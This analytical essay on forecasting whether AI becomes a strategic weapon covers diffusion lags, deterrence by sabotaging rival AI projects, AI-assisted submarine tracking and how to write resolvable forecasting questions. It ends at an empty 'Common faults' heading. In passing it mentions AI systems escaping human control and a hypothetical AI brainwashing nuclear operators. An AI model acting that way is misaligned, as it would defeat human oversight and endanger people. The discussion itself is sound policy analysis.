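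| (a) Strategic effects of its own | None | None, though AI improves many ordinary weapons | Perhaps one, from a use nobody foresees now |
| (b) Alters existing strategic weapons | Better sensors and planning, but no nuclear power changes how it bases its forces | One or two nuclear powers change their basing or warning systems | Most nuclear powers have reorganised around AI |
| (c) Raises national power generally | Clear gains in a few industries | Gains across the economies that adopt AI best | Those countries' armed forces are clearly stronger too |

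The reasoning is strongest on claim (c), which the historical studies address, and weakest on claim (a). Long lags occur when a whole economy or army has to absorb a technology. Submarines spread much faster. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets by 1913. A small specialised unit might likewise build and use an AI weapon within about a decade, even if armies as a whole took until the 2050s to reorganise.

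In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar concession in their newsletter, writing that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their case against catastrophic misuse therefore depends on defenders keeping up with attackers, and the history of electricity has little bearing on whether they will.

Claim (b) falls in between. A navy could assign one specialised branch to track enemy submarines, which would shorten the lag. But radar was also a specialised use, and it took about half a century to develop from Hertz's discovery.

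Several developments before 2036 would count against the slow view:

- Productivity grows much faster than before across most of an economy, for several years in a row.
- A country with a weak AI industry uses AI throughout its armed forces as well as the United States does.
- A single AI weapon shifts the balance of power before the broader gains arrive.

A new model or a record test score would not be evidence against the slow view. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that their thesis concerns adoption, so neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. This makes the slow view hard to confirm early, because a decade without large military effects would also fit the view that AI will never have any.

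### Adoption in 2026

The US Defense Department has given its staff access to AI very quickly, whereas the US Navy took 15 years to adopt radio. The department launched GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial chatbots and similar tools, in December 2025, and MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reported over a million users within two months. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, reported that the department's AI users rose from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year. By September 2026, more than two million people out of a workforce of about three million used the platform in a single week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

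Defenders of the slow view answer that "deployment is not diffusion", as the guide puts it, because diffusion depends on how much people use a tool and what they use it for. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reports that about half a million people, a quarter of GenAI.mil's weekly users, were "power users". In BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, early users praised it for memos and slides, but some doubted that it made the military more powerful. The department had also ordered staff to use it, so the usage numbers are weak evidence that staff found it useful.

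Some of the evidence is harder to dismiss. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that by July 2026 a task force had placed technical experts in operational units to change how those units worked. This kind of reorganisation was the slowest part of adopting electricity. At the Pentagon it began within months, although nobody yet knows how long it will take to finish. The Pentagon's "commercial-first" buying policy (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*) fits the prediction that armed forces will depend on civilian industry.

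The reported use of Claude for targeting in the war with Iran is a more serious military use than writing memos, but a technology can be used in combat early and still spread slowly. Russia jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, only four years after the British fleet got its first radio sets, yet air forces did not fully equip themselves with radio until the late 1930s.

The economy has changed less. The journalist Derek Thompson, who set out the dispute in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepts that the economic effects so far look like those of a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan summarise his evidence: economic growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. This counts against predictions of mass unemployment within a year or two, but it can't be used to tell a 20-year lag from a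 40-year one, because neither would have much effect on national statistics this soon.

### Whether the old lags still apply

The studies that found long lags mainly cover the steam engine, electricity, and information and communications technology. With so few cases, a forecaster can use Laplace's rule of succession. If s of n past cases went a certain way, the rule gives the next case a (s + 1)/(n + 2) chance of going the same way. Three slow cases out of three give 80%, so AI would have a 20% chance of spreading faster. This estimate assumes that the three cases are a fair sample, but scholars chose them knowing how they had turned out. Ding and Dafoe have only the electricity case for military effects, and they acknowledge this limit.

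Lags may also be getting shorter. Ding and Dafoe mention evidence for this in a footnote, but it depends on the starting date. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came in the 1990s. That lag is short if counted from the personal computer, but about fifty years if counted from the transistor. If AI's lag were half of electricity's 40 years, its main effects would arrive in the early 2030s, and most of the table's predictions for 2036 would fail.

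A further objection is that AI can help people adopt it more than any earlier technology could. An AI system can write the software that connects it to older systems and teach staff to use it, whereas a dynamo could not train electricians or redesign a factory. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a version of this objection in their review of Ding's book, where they ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that further AI progress has to wait for each wave of deployment, and *Lab vs. Life*, a critique of their view, asks how long each wave would take.

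Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main obstacles to adopting a technology are often not technical. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Their argument is weaker for armed forces in wartime, when a government can suspend its own rules and force officers to reorganise. War does not remove every obstacle, though. When the First World War cut off Russia's imports of electrical parts, its factories could not make replacements even with government support.

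Narayanan and Kapoor also write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. Forecasters who are unsure which timetable is right should therefore avoid averaging the two. Someone who gives a 70% chance to large military effects around 2055 and a 30% chance to large effects around 2032 would get an average date of 2048, which is unlikely under either view. Reporting both dates with their probabilities would be more accurate, and more useful to a defence ministry, which would have to prepare very differently for each.

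## Reasoning that AI could give one state a decisive advantage

People who expect sudden change think AI could speed up its own development inside a few laboratories, long before most of society has adopted it. The state that controlled those laboratories might then gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals. Others expect slow change, and base that view on how long armies and economies took to absorb earlier technologies.

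The argument has four steps. AI speeds up AI research, and one state gains a large lead as a result. That state turns its lead into military means its rivals cannot match. Before its rivals can catch up, it uses those means or they come to fear that it will. Because every step has to hold, the whole argument is less likely to hold than any single step. A forecaster who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have held, should give the whole argument 24%. At 50% a step, the figure falls to 6%. These figures cover only one route to a decisive advantage. A navy could learn to track submarines with AI even if AI never sped up AI research.

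### Faster research and the size of the lead

Companies already rely on AI coding agents to build new AI systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call this arguably the early stage of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half also gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Someone who held both views would see at least a 25% chance that AI reaches that level by 2047 and then causes such a speed-up. Expected dates have moved closer since 2023, and many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

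Leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected papers by AI agents, which suggests that the agents still can't do some of the work.

Faster research would not necessarily leave one country far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project in much the same way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from that history that rival AI teams would stay close behind even a project as secret as Los Alamos.

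In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. Theft would also help a rival less, because a model that took three months to steal and get running would be two and a half years out of date by the same measure.

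Even a five-year lead may not give a state a decisive advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it could not stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

Much also depends on China's aims. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) describe eight possible "AI worlds", which differ in how fast AI progresses, how easily others can copy a breakthrough, and whether China races for the most advanced systems or concentrates on spreading useful ones. A decisive advantage is most plausible in the two worlds where progress accelerates and copying is hard. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's. If that continues, an American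 lead could grow, but Chinese leaders might also be slower to see it as a threat.

### Wonder weapons

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). Such a model, he said, might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gave a decisive military advantage to whoever had it first. His example was a cyber attack so thorough that the victim could not strike back by the same means.

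The other four problems were broader shifts in the balance of power, help for non-experts who want to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that escape human control, and instability caused by the race itself. A wonder weapon would satisfy claim (a), that an AI system itself produces strategic effects. The broader shifts fit claims (b) and (c) better, and on those Mitre comes close to the slow view. He told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first.

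Hendrycks and Khoja also expect "superweapons", such as advanced missile defences, new drones and comprehensively destructive cyberweapons. They think no single weapon would matter as much as the ability to keep inventing and fielding new ones faster than anyone else.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in the Perry World House collection. He argues that an AI might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, run production lines and retrain the armed forces. Each task involves thousands of decisions on which people have conflicting interests, and rivals would have time to respond. Fearon also doubts that greater wealth would give a state much power over a nuclear-armed enemy. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of South Korea, China or the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares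 conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

The point about factories does not apply to software, which a state can copy in seconds. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least briefly, if it could disable an enemy's military communications while keeping its own networks secure, though he does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides had such tools, he expects they would discourage war slightly, because commanders could not be sure that complex operations would work. The wonder-weapon argument is therefore most plausible for a cyber weapon that only one state has, and only until its rivals find a defence.

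### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) ask what rivals would do if they saw one state heading for a decisive advantage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies because all have valuable civilian uses but could cause harm on a vast scale. They recommend that states deter each other from seeking dominance, keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, and use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

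"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the deterrence part of its plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, without threatening to sabotage the project. The sabotage would be covert at first, with an open attack on data centres as a last resort. Each state would hold back because it knew its rivals would respond this way.

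MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds, whereas nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that governments do sabotage projects they fear. But North Korea built its weapons anyway, and Germany and Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

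Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and nobody can say which improvement should trigger an attack. A state might also hide its project, or rebuild it elsewhere after an attack. Sabotage could also lead to nuclear war. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply, argue that a state has little reason to give in to the threat, because it would lose about as much by giving up its AI programme as by ignoring the threat and being sabotaged.

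Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast to react to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this takes months to years. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis calls the scheme unlikely to be stable but accepts that states cannot be expected to do nothing.

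Hendrycks and Khoja answer Rehman's objection by arguing that a state determined to carry on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. However, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that such protection creates a new danger, because missile strikes would be the only threat left if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage.

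This theory does not imply that AI will probably become a strategic weapon. If deterrence by sabotage works, no state gains a decisive advantage, and claim (a) does not come true by this route. If it fails because governments miss the danger or are afraid to act, one state might pull ahead. If it fails because they do act, the result could be a war over AI in which no side uses a decisive AI weapon. Wildeford and Delaney complain that *Superintelligence Strategy* never makes clear whether it predicts or recommends sabotage.

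Governments could also attack over an advantage that does not exist. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the Perry World House collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for war and peace than what it can do. Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to expect restraint. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. CNAS already advises the US government to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

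### The route through nuclear forces

AI could also upset the strategic balance by changing what nuclear weapons can do, which is claim (b). This would not require superintelligence or even a large lead in AI.

Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects the world to become intrinsically more dangerous over the next 15 years. Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, focuses on targets that survive by moving or hiding, such as submarines, many missiles, aircraft carriers and groups of leaders. Until recently, nobody could track them reliably. AI can now combine scraps of information from many sources, much as a car insurer uses data from a customer's phone to work out whether a parent or a teenager is driving. A government that thought a rival could find its submarines and mobile missiles would lose confidence in its second-strike capability. RAND considered AI's effect on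 nuclear stability in 2018, looking ahead to 2040.

Finding most of these weapons would not be enough for an attacker. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and its enemy has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has a 60% chance of destroying all ten. At 99% each, it has a 90% chance, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation. The chances might not be independent, because a single new detection method could work against every submarine. Complete success and complete failure would then both be more likely.

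The attacker could not know these percentages either. Fearon argues that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps, involving sensors, missiles and the people who operate them, and that no state can rehearse it under real conditions. He cites Edward Geist of RAND, who thinks that combining the sensor data well enough may be beyond any possible computer. The defender can make the task harder with decoys, which AI can also help design. Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely. Russia's worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences cannot stop.

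Countermeasures take time and money, and how quickly a state adopts them depends on its politics and its armed forces. An attacker might therefore have better odds than before for a few years. Fearon doubts that a leader would launch a planned attack on that basis. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will attack first.

Bracken's alarm is compatible with much of this, because he forecasts growing danger rather than one state's dominance. He writes that no technological advantage lasts long, since others copy it or come up with something better. Fearon's reasons for rejecting a decisive advantage also partly support claim (b). If nuclear powers respond by moving, hiding or enlarging their forces, they will keep their second-strike capability, but AI will have changed strategic weapons in the way claim (b) describes.

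AI might also make nuclear threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, explain that such threats usually fail because carrying one out against a nuclear-armed country would invite a devastating reply, and because there is a strong norm against using nuclear weapons. Neither would restrain a machine programmed to launch. In a survey experiment, they gave members of the UK Parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country that comes to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

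People reading a scenario may not react as a cabinet would in a real crisis. Russia would also have to convince NATO that it could not switch the system off. Still, the experiment is evidence that claim (b) could come true with very little progress in AI. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand to guarantee retaliation. If the system detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a more junior officer, who would still make the decision.

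The Arms Control Association is more concerned about accidents than deliberate threats. It reports that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control. AI may give commanders less time to decide and omit peaceful options from those it presents, and people under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement. Governments increasingly agree that a human must authorise any launch, but they haven't agreed on what that means and have no way to enforce it. These problems could raise the risk of nuclear war without giving any state an advantage, so a forecaster should estimate that risk separately from the chance of a successful first strike.

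### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of this reasoning draws on the early nuclear age. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* examines 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The comparison holds best for the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory, and some tried to keep their research secret, with limited success at best.

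Fear of a rival's lead is another similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent and refused. One work Hatz reviewed concludes that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If AI follows the same pattern, governments will be least able to agree on limits while one of them is clearly ahead.

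The nuclear comparison also fails in other ways. AI has far more uses, as Horowitz and Kahn pointed out. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research. AI also consists largely of software, which inspectors find harder to count than uranium. And no event has united governments about the dangers of AI as the bombing of Hiroshima did about nuclear weapons.

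As Narayanan and Kapoor noted, AGI would also have no equivalent of a test explosion. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of observing when a rival has crossed the threshold among the first and most obvious limits of the nuclear analogy. In 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days, but a laboratory that automated its research would leave no such trace. Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that states will find it harder to watch each other's progress than the theory assumes. Sarah Kreps, also writing in the Perry World House collection, thinks this period of uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself and that faster progress might therefore make the world safer. Miles Brundage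 replies in the same volume that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety.

Hatz argues that the analogy is useful despite these differences, because it provides concepts, shows which policies failed and should be avoided, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons for policymakers to study the analogy, but they don't help estimate a probability. Hatz included only works that draw on the nuclear precedent, so the number of such works isn't evidence that the precedent is apt. There has also been only one nuclear revolution, and a reference class with one member gives no useful base rate.

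### What this reasoning predicts

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that a race for superintelligence could cause confrontations worse than the Cuban missile crisis within a decade. Bracken's 15-year period ends in 2041. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that armed forces and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. The table shows what the fast view implies if AI research becomes fully automated in the early 2030s.

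| Claim | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Strategic effects of its own | One state may briefly have a cyber weapon that others cannot match | One state has a decisive advantage, or its rivals have prevented one by sabotage, agreement or war | The outcome has lasted, or rivals have caught up and the advantage has gone |
| (b) Alters existing strategic weapons | At least one nuclear power changes how it hides or bases its forces because of AI | Most nuclear powers have done so, and some have automated part of their system for retaliation | Nuclear deterrence depends on new ways of hiding, or no longer protects every nuclear power |
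| (c) Raises national power generally | Growth in the leading country speeds up sharply | The leader is far richer than its rivals | The gap persists unless others have copied the technology |

If the 2023 survey's date of 2047 is more accurate, the 2046 entries for claims (a) and (c) would shift to about 2060. The entries for claim (b) would shift less, because tracking submarines does not require automated research, and the fast and slow views on that claim are only about ten years apart.

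If AI did its own research for several years and China and the United States stayed within months of each other, that would be strong evidence against the idea of a runaway lead. If one of them pulled several years ahead and still could not force concessions from nuclear-armed rivals, Fearon would have been right about wonder weapons. It would be evidence against claim (b) if nuclear powers still relied on the same submarines and mobile missiles in 2041 and had taken no costly new measures to protect them. Some of those measures would be secret, so seeing no change would be weaker evidence than seeing one.

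Brundage forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, which will soon provide an early check on the timetable. If AI clearly falls short, that would be a reason to move the dates in the table later. Even if the forecast proves right, it would support only the first step of the argument, because AI that can do office work may still not give anyone a weapon.

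Defenders of the fast view can escape any such test by assuming a more powerful AI. Fearon calls this "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. For example, if a state disconnects its nuclear command systems from outside networks, someone can imagine an AI that brainwashes the operators. Fearon does not claim to have an answer to that scenario, but notes that a country facing such an AI would have worse problems than the safety of its missiles.

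## Writing questions that events can settle

Forecasters can explain away a failed prediction if its terms are still open to interpretation when the deadline arrives. Ronald Howard, an engineering professor at Stanford University, proposed the clairvoyance test to check for this. A question passes if a clairvoyant who has read every future newspaper and can look up any future measurement could answer it without asking what it meant. Howard later specified that the clairvoyant knows every event and measurable quantity but has no judgement. A question that relies on words such as "significant" or "strategic" therefore fails, because someone has to judge whether they apply.

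Nearly every term in "AI will be a strategic weapon by 2040" is ambiguous. The clairvoyant would have to ask whether "AI" covers a missile that uses a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) only to filter noise out of a radio signal. The clairvoyant would also need to know whether a weapon counts once a laboratory has built it or only when someone has used it, whether it counts if nobody outside the owner's government knows about it, and whether "by 2040" includes 2040 itself. "Strategic" could refer to any of claims (a), (b) and (c).

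### Four questions in place of one

These four questions come much closer to passing:

- **Claim (a), blackout:** Between 2027 and the end of 2039, will a cyber attack cut off electricity to at least half the households in a country of more than ten million people for 14 days in a row, before any foreign army has entered its territory? And will that country's government publish a finding by the end of 2044 that AI systems carried out most steps of the attack without human direction?
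- **Claim (b), submarines:** Will the share of any nuclear power's warheads assigned to submarines, as estimated by the Federation of American Scientists, be at least 20 percentage points lower at the end of 2039 than at the end of 2026? And will that country's head of government or defence minister have publicly named AI-assisted tracking as a reason?
- **Claim (b), launch:** By the end of 2039, will the government of a nuclear-armed state have announced that it operates a computer system able to launch nuclear weapons without a further human decision?
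- **Claim (c), productivity:** Take the ten OECD countries where the largest share of firms used AI in 2030 and the ten where the smallest share did. According to OECD figures, will average output per hour worked grow at least one percentage point a year faster in the first group from 2030 to 2039?

Each question leaves out part of the claim it stands for. Claim (a) also requires that the attackers could not have done the same with older tools. No one can observe what would have happened without AI, so the blackout question relies on a government's finding instead. That government might keep its finding secret, or blame AI to excuse its own poor defences. The productivity question does not cover armed forces, and countries that adopt AI early may grow faster for other reasons.

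The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, since a 13-day blackout would count as a "no". Asking the same question for 3, 14 and 30 days takes little extra work and shows how much the forecast depends on the cut-off.

Where no suitable statistic exists, a panel of experts can settle a question. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. One question was whether American, Russian or Chinese missile submarines would become "significantly less reliable" for retaliation by 2030 because of better tracking. A majority of a panel of at least five experts will decide the answer. Under the rules, the change would count as significant if military experts were only 75% as confident in the submarines as five years earlier, but not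 if they were 95% as confident, and the rules don't specify how to treat 85%.

A clairvoyant could foresee how the panel will vote, so the question passes. But forecasters have to predict the opinions of panelists who haven't been chosen yet and may never see the secret naval data. The rules also exclude a fleet that stayed hidden only because it was improved. This exclusion makes sense in a study of nuclear war risk, but it would be a mistake for claim (b), because improvements made to escape AI tracking would support the claim.

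### How secrecy lowers a forecast

Evidence about nuclear command and control is mostly secret, which changes what a forecast about it means. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), for example, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and the forecasting platform Metaculus put questions about the United States and China to a team from the platform's most accurate 2% of forecasters.

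Forecasters estimated the chances that the United States and China would each make a neural network an essential part of their nuclear command and control by 1 January 2028, according to credible public reports available on 1 January 2038. The network had to do at least one job from a list that included choosing targets, planning missile trajectories and cleaning up noisy signals. War games did not count. The median forecast was 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

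Yet the forecasters thought China was more likely to adopt neural networks, because it had made AI a priority and had fewer old systems in the way. One forecaster's figures show how secrecy could reverse the order. If false reports are ignored, the probability of a "yes" is

P(adopted and made public) = P(adopted) × P(made public, if adopted)

This forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of adoption and a 35% chance of disclosing it if it did, so the chance of disclosed adoption was 21%. For China the figures were 70% and 15%, so the chance was 10.5%. Someone who read only the combined figures would conclude that the forecaster thought American adoption was twice as likely as Chinese adoption, when the forecaster actually thought it was less likely.

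To get the probability of adoption, a reader has to divide the published forecast by the chance of disclosure. A 20% forecast implies a 57% chance of adoption if the chance of disclosure is 35%, and a 25% chance if disclosure is 80% likely. The forecast and the chance of disclosure should come from the same person. Dividing the group's 15% forecast for China by this forecaster's 15% chance of disclosure would give a 100% chance of Chinese adoption, although the forecaster put it at 70%.

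Secrecy also limits what anyone can learn from the outcome. Suppose no report has appeared by 2038. By Bayes' rule, this forecaster's probability that the United States had adopted neural networks by 2028 should fall from 60% to 49%:

(0.60 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.49

For China it should fall only from 70% to 66%, because the forecaster expected silence either way. The Brier scores would be 0.044 for the United States and 0.011 for China. China's score would be better because the forecaster expected more secrecy there, so it would be weak evidence that the forecaster had judged Chinese adoption correctly.

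The ten years between the two dates leave time for leaks and declassified papers, but they also delay any "no" until 2038. Forecasters can make such a question more useful by giving both factors separately, even though only their product can be scored.

Another solution is to ask about public acts. Williams and colleagues asked whether all eight states that openly have nuclear weapons would declare by 2030 that humans will remain in control of launches. Secret agreements did not count. Forecasters can settle the question from published documents, but a state might sign the declaration and automate its forces anyway. This is less of a problem for the launch question above, because an automated threat deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it.

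### What can be scored by December 2026

Most of the 2022 forecasts have deadlines in 2028 or later. The table shows their position in December 2026, but not whether any of the events has happened.

| Question | Median forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks in nuclear command and control | US 20%, China 15% | Adoption deadline 2028, disclosure deadline 2038 |
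| US puts an armed uncrewed vessel into service | September 2025 | Median date has passed |
| China does the same | May 2026 | Median date has passed |
| China's share of high-impact AI papers in 2027 | 30%, up from about 24% in 2021 | Year not yet begun |
| Chinese troops fight in foreign or contested territory, with at least five deaths | 27% | Open until 2028 |
| US–China air or sea incident with military casualties | 19% | Open until 2028 |
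| China abandons its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first | 5% | Open until 2028 |
| China tests a nuclear weapon | 8% | Open until 2028 |

The two vessel forecasts are the only ones that can be scored on dates already past. The forecasters also gave the United States a 75% chance of fielding an armed uncrewed vessel before November 2027, and China a 71% chance by January 2028. Drawing a straight line between these points and the medians gives about 64% for the United States and 57% for China by December 2026. If the public record shows that the United States has fielded such a vessel outside tests and exercises, the US forecast scores 0.13. Otherwise it scores 0.41. The corresponding scores for China are 0.18 and 0.32. Secrecy could affect these scores too, because some of the forecasters suspected in 2022 that both countries already had such vessels in service.

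The questions that run to 2028 can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline, so scoring only the settled ones in December 2026 would count only events that happened. A forecaster who gave 5% to each of twenty events, one of which happened early, would look badly wrong until the other nineteen deadlines passed. It is fairer to wait for the deadlines, or to score every question using the forecast's implied probability that the event would have happened by the scoring date. At a steady yearly risk, a 19% chance from September 2022 to January 2028 implies about a 15% chance by December 2026. If the event hasn't happened by then, the chance that it happens in the last 13 months is about 4%.

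### Asking what a policy would change

Governments also want to know what they can do about a risk. Forecasters can help by answering conditional questions, about how likely one event is if another happens. Williams and colleagues used them to study the risk that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert put this risk at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%.

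In their first survey, participants estimated how likely various events were by 2030, and then the risk of catastrophe if each event happened and if it did not. These answers have to fit together:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if it happens) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if it does not)

An expert who held the median views would give a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and expect it to multiply the risk by 2.3. That expert's 5% forecast would rise to 11.5% after an invasion, so it would have to fall to about 2.8% without one. Fifty of the 151 participants gave at least one set of answers that could not all be true or that contradicted their written reasons. The researchers dropped those answers, which were fewer than 5% of the total.

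The survey can also show which events forecasters consider important. The median participant would not have changed their risk estimate if missile submarines became easier to detect. Those who would have changed it disagreed about whether the risk would rise or fall. This matters for forecasting claim (b) because AI could alter strategic weapons without making a catastrophe more likely.

A conditional forecast can reflect what an event would indicate as well as what it would cause. If Russia and the United States signed an arms agreement, a forecaster might lower their estimate of the risk of war because there would be fewer weapons, or because the signing showed that relations had improved. Only the reduction in weapons would be an effect of the agreement. Participants in the first survey could count both, but in the second, which was about policies, Williams and colleagues told participants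 to count only the effects of the policy.

One of these policies concerned AI in nuclear command and control. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would agree on a way to assess its risks, then suspend the uses they judged most dangerous. To count, both steps had to happen before 1 January 2027. The median expert thought this would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 0.8, and the median superforecaster by 0.93. Applied to each group's median estimate of the risk, those factors would lower it from 5% to 4% for the experts and from 1% to 0.93% for the superforecasters. The experts gave the policy a 20% chance of happening, and the superforecasters 9%, even if the deadline were three years later.

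Participants estimated each policy's effect as if work on it began immediately. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had explained that this assumption separates a policy's effect from the chance that anyone adopts it. Without it, a steep carbon tax might work well but look useless in a forecast, because the forecaster expects politicians to pass it only after rising seas have flooded Florida.

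Events cannot settle forecasts of a policy's effects in the usual way. If the policy is never adopted, the forecast's condition is not met, and if it is adopted, nobody can see what would have happened without it. Karger and colleagues suggest "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters also predict what other skilled forecasters will answer, so they can be scored within days. But a group that shares a mistaken belief can score well, so the method is a better test of whether forecasters understand each other's reasoning than of whether they are right.

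### Early questions about late outcomes

Most of the four questions above will not be settled before 2039. Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between questions that events will settle soon and questions that clearly matter. They recommend sets of early indicators, each closely related to the final outcome but not to the others, so that every answer adds new information.

To compare possible indicators, they propose an "evidence ratio". Forecasters estimate the final outcome twice, once assuming the early event happens and once assuming it does not. Leaving aside a small constant, the ratio is

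evidence ratio = gap between the two average forecasts / average spread of forecasts within each case

In one invented example, forecasters give world economic growth a 45% chance of exceeding 15% a year by 2045 if AI passes a programming test by 2030, and a 10% chance if it does not. If the forecasts had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in each case, the ratio of the 35-point gap to the standard deviation would be 3.5. For a question about a baseball game, the ratio would be zero, because the growth forecast would be the same whichever team won.

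A question with a high ratio is of little use if the early event will almost certainly never happen. Karger and colleagues point out that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase fears of human extinction, but they put its probability below one in 100,000. Deadly naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but would barely change the long-run forecast. The best questions lie between these extremes. Even then, the ratio only measures how much forecasters think they would learn from an event. If they all misunderstand how AI affects submarines, they may agree on a useless indicator.

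### Common faults

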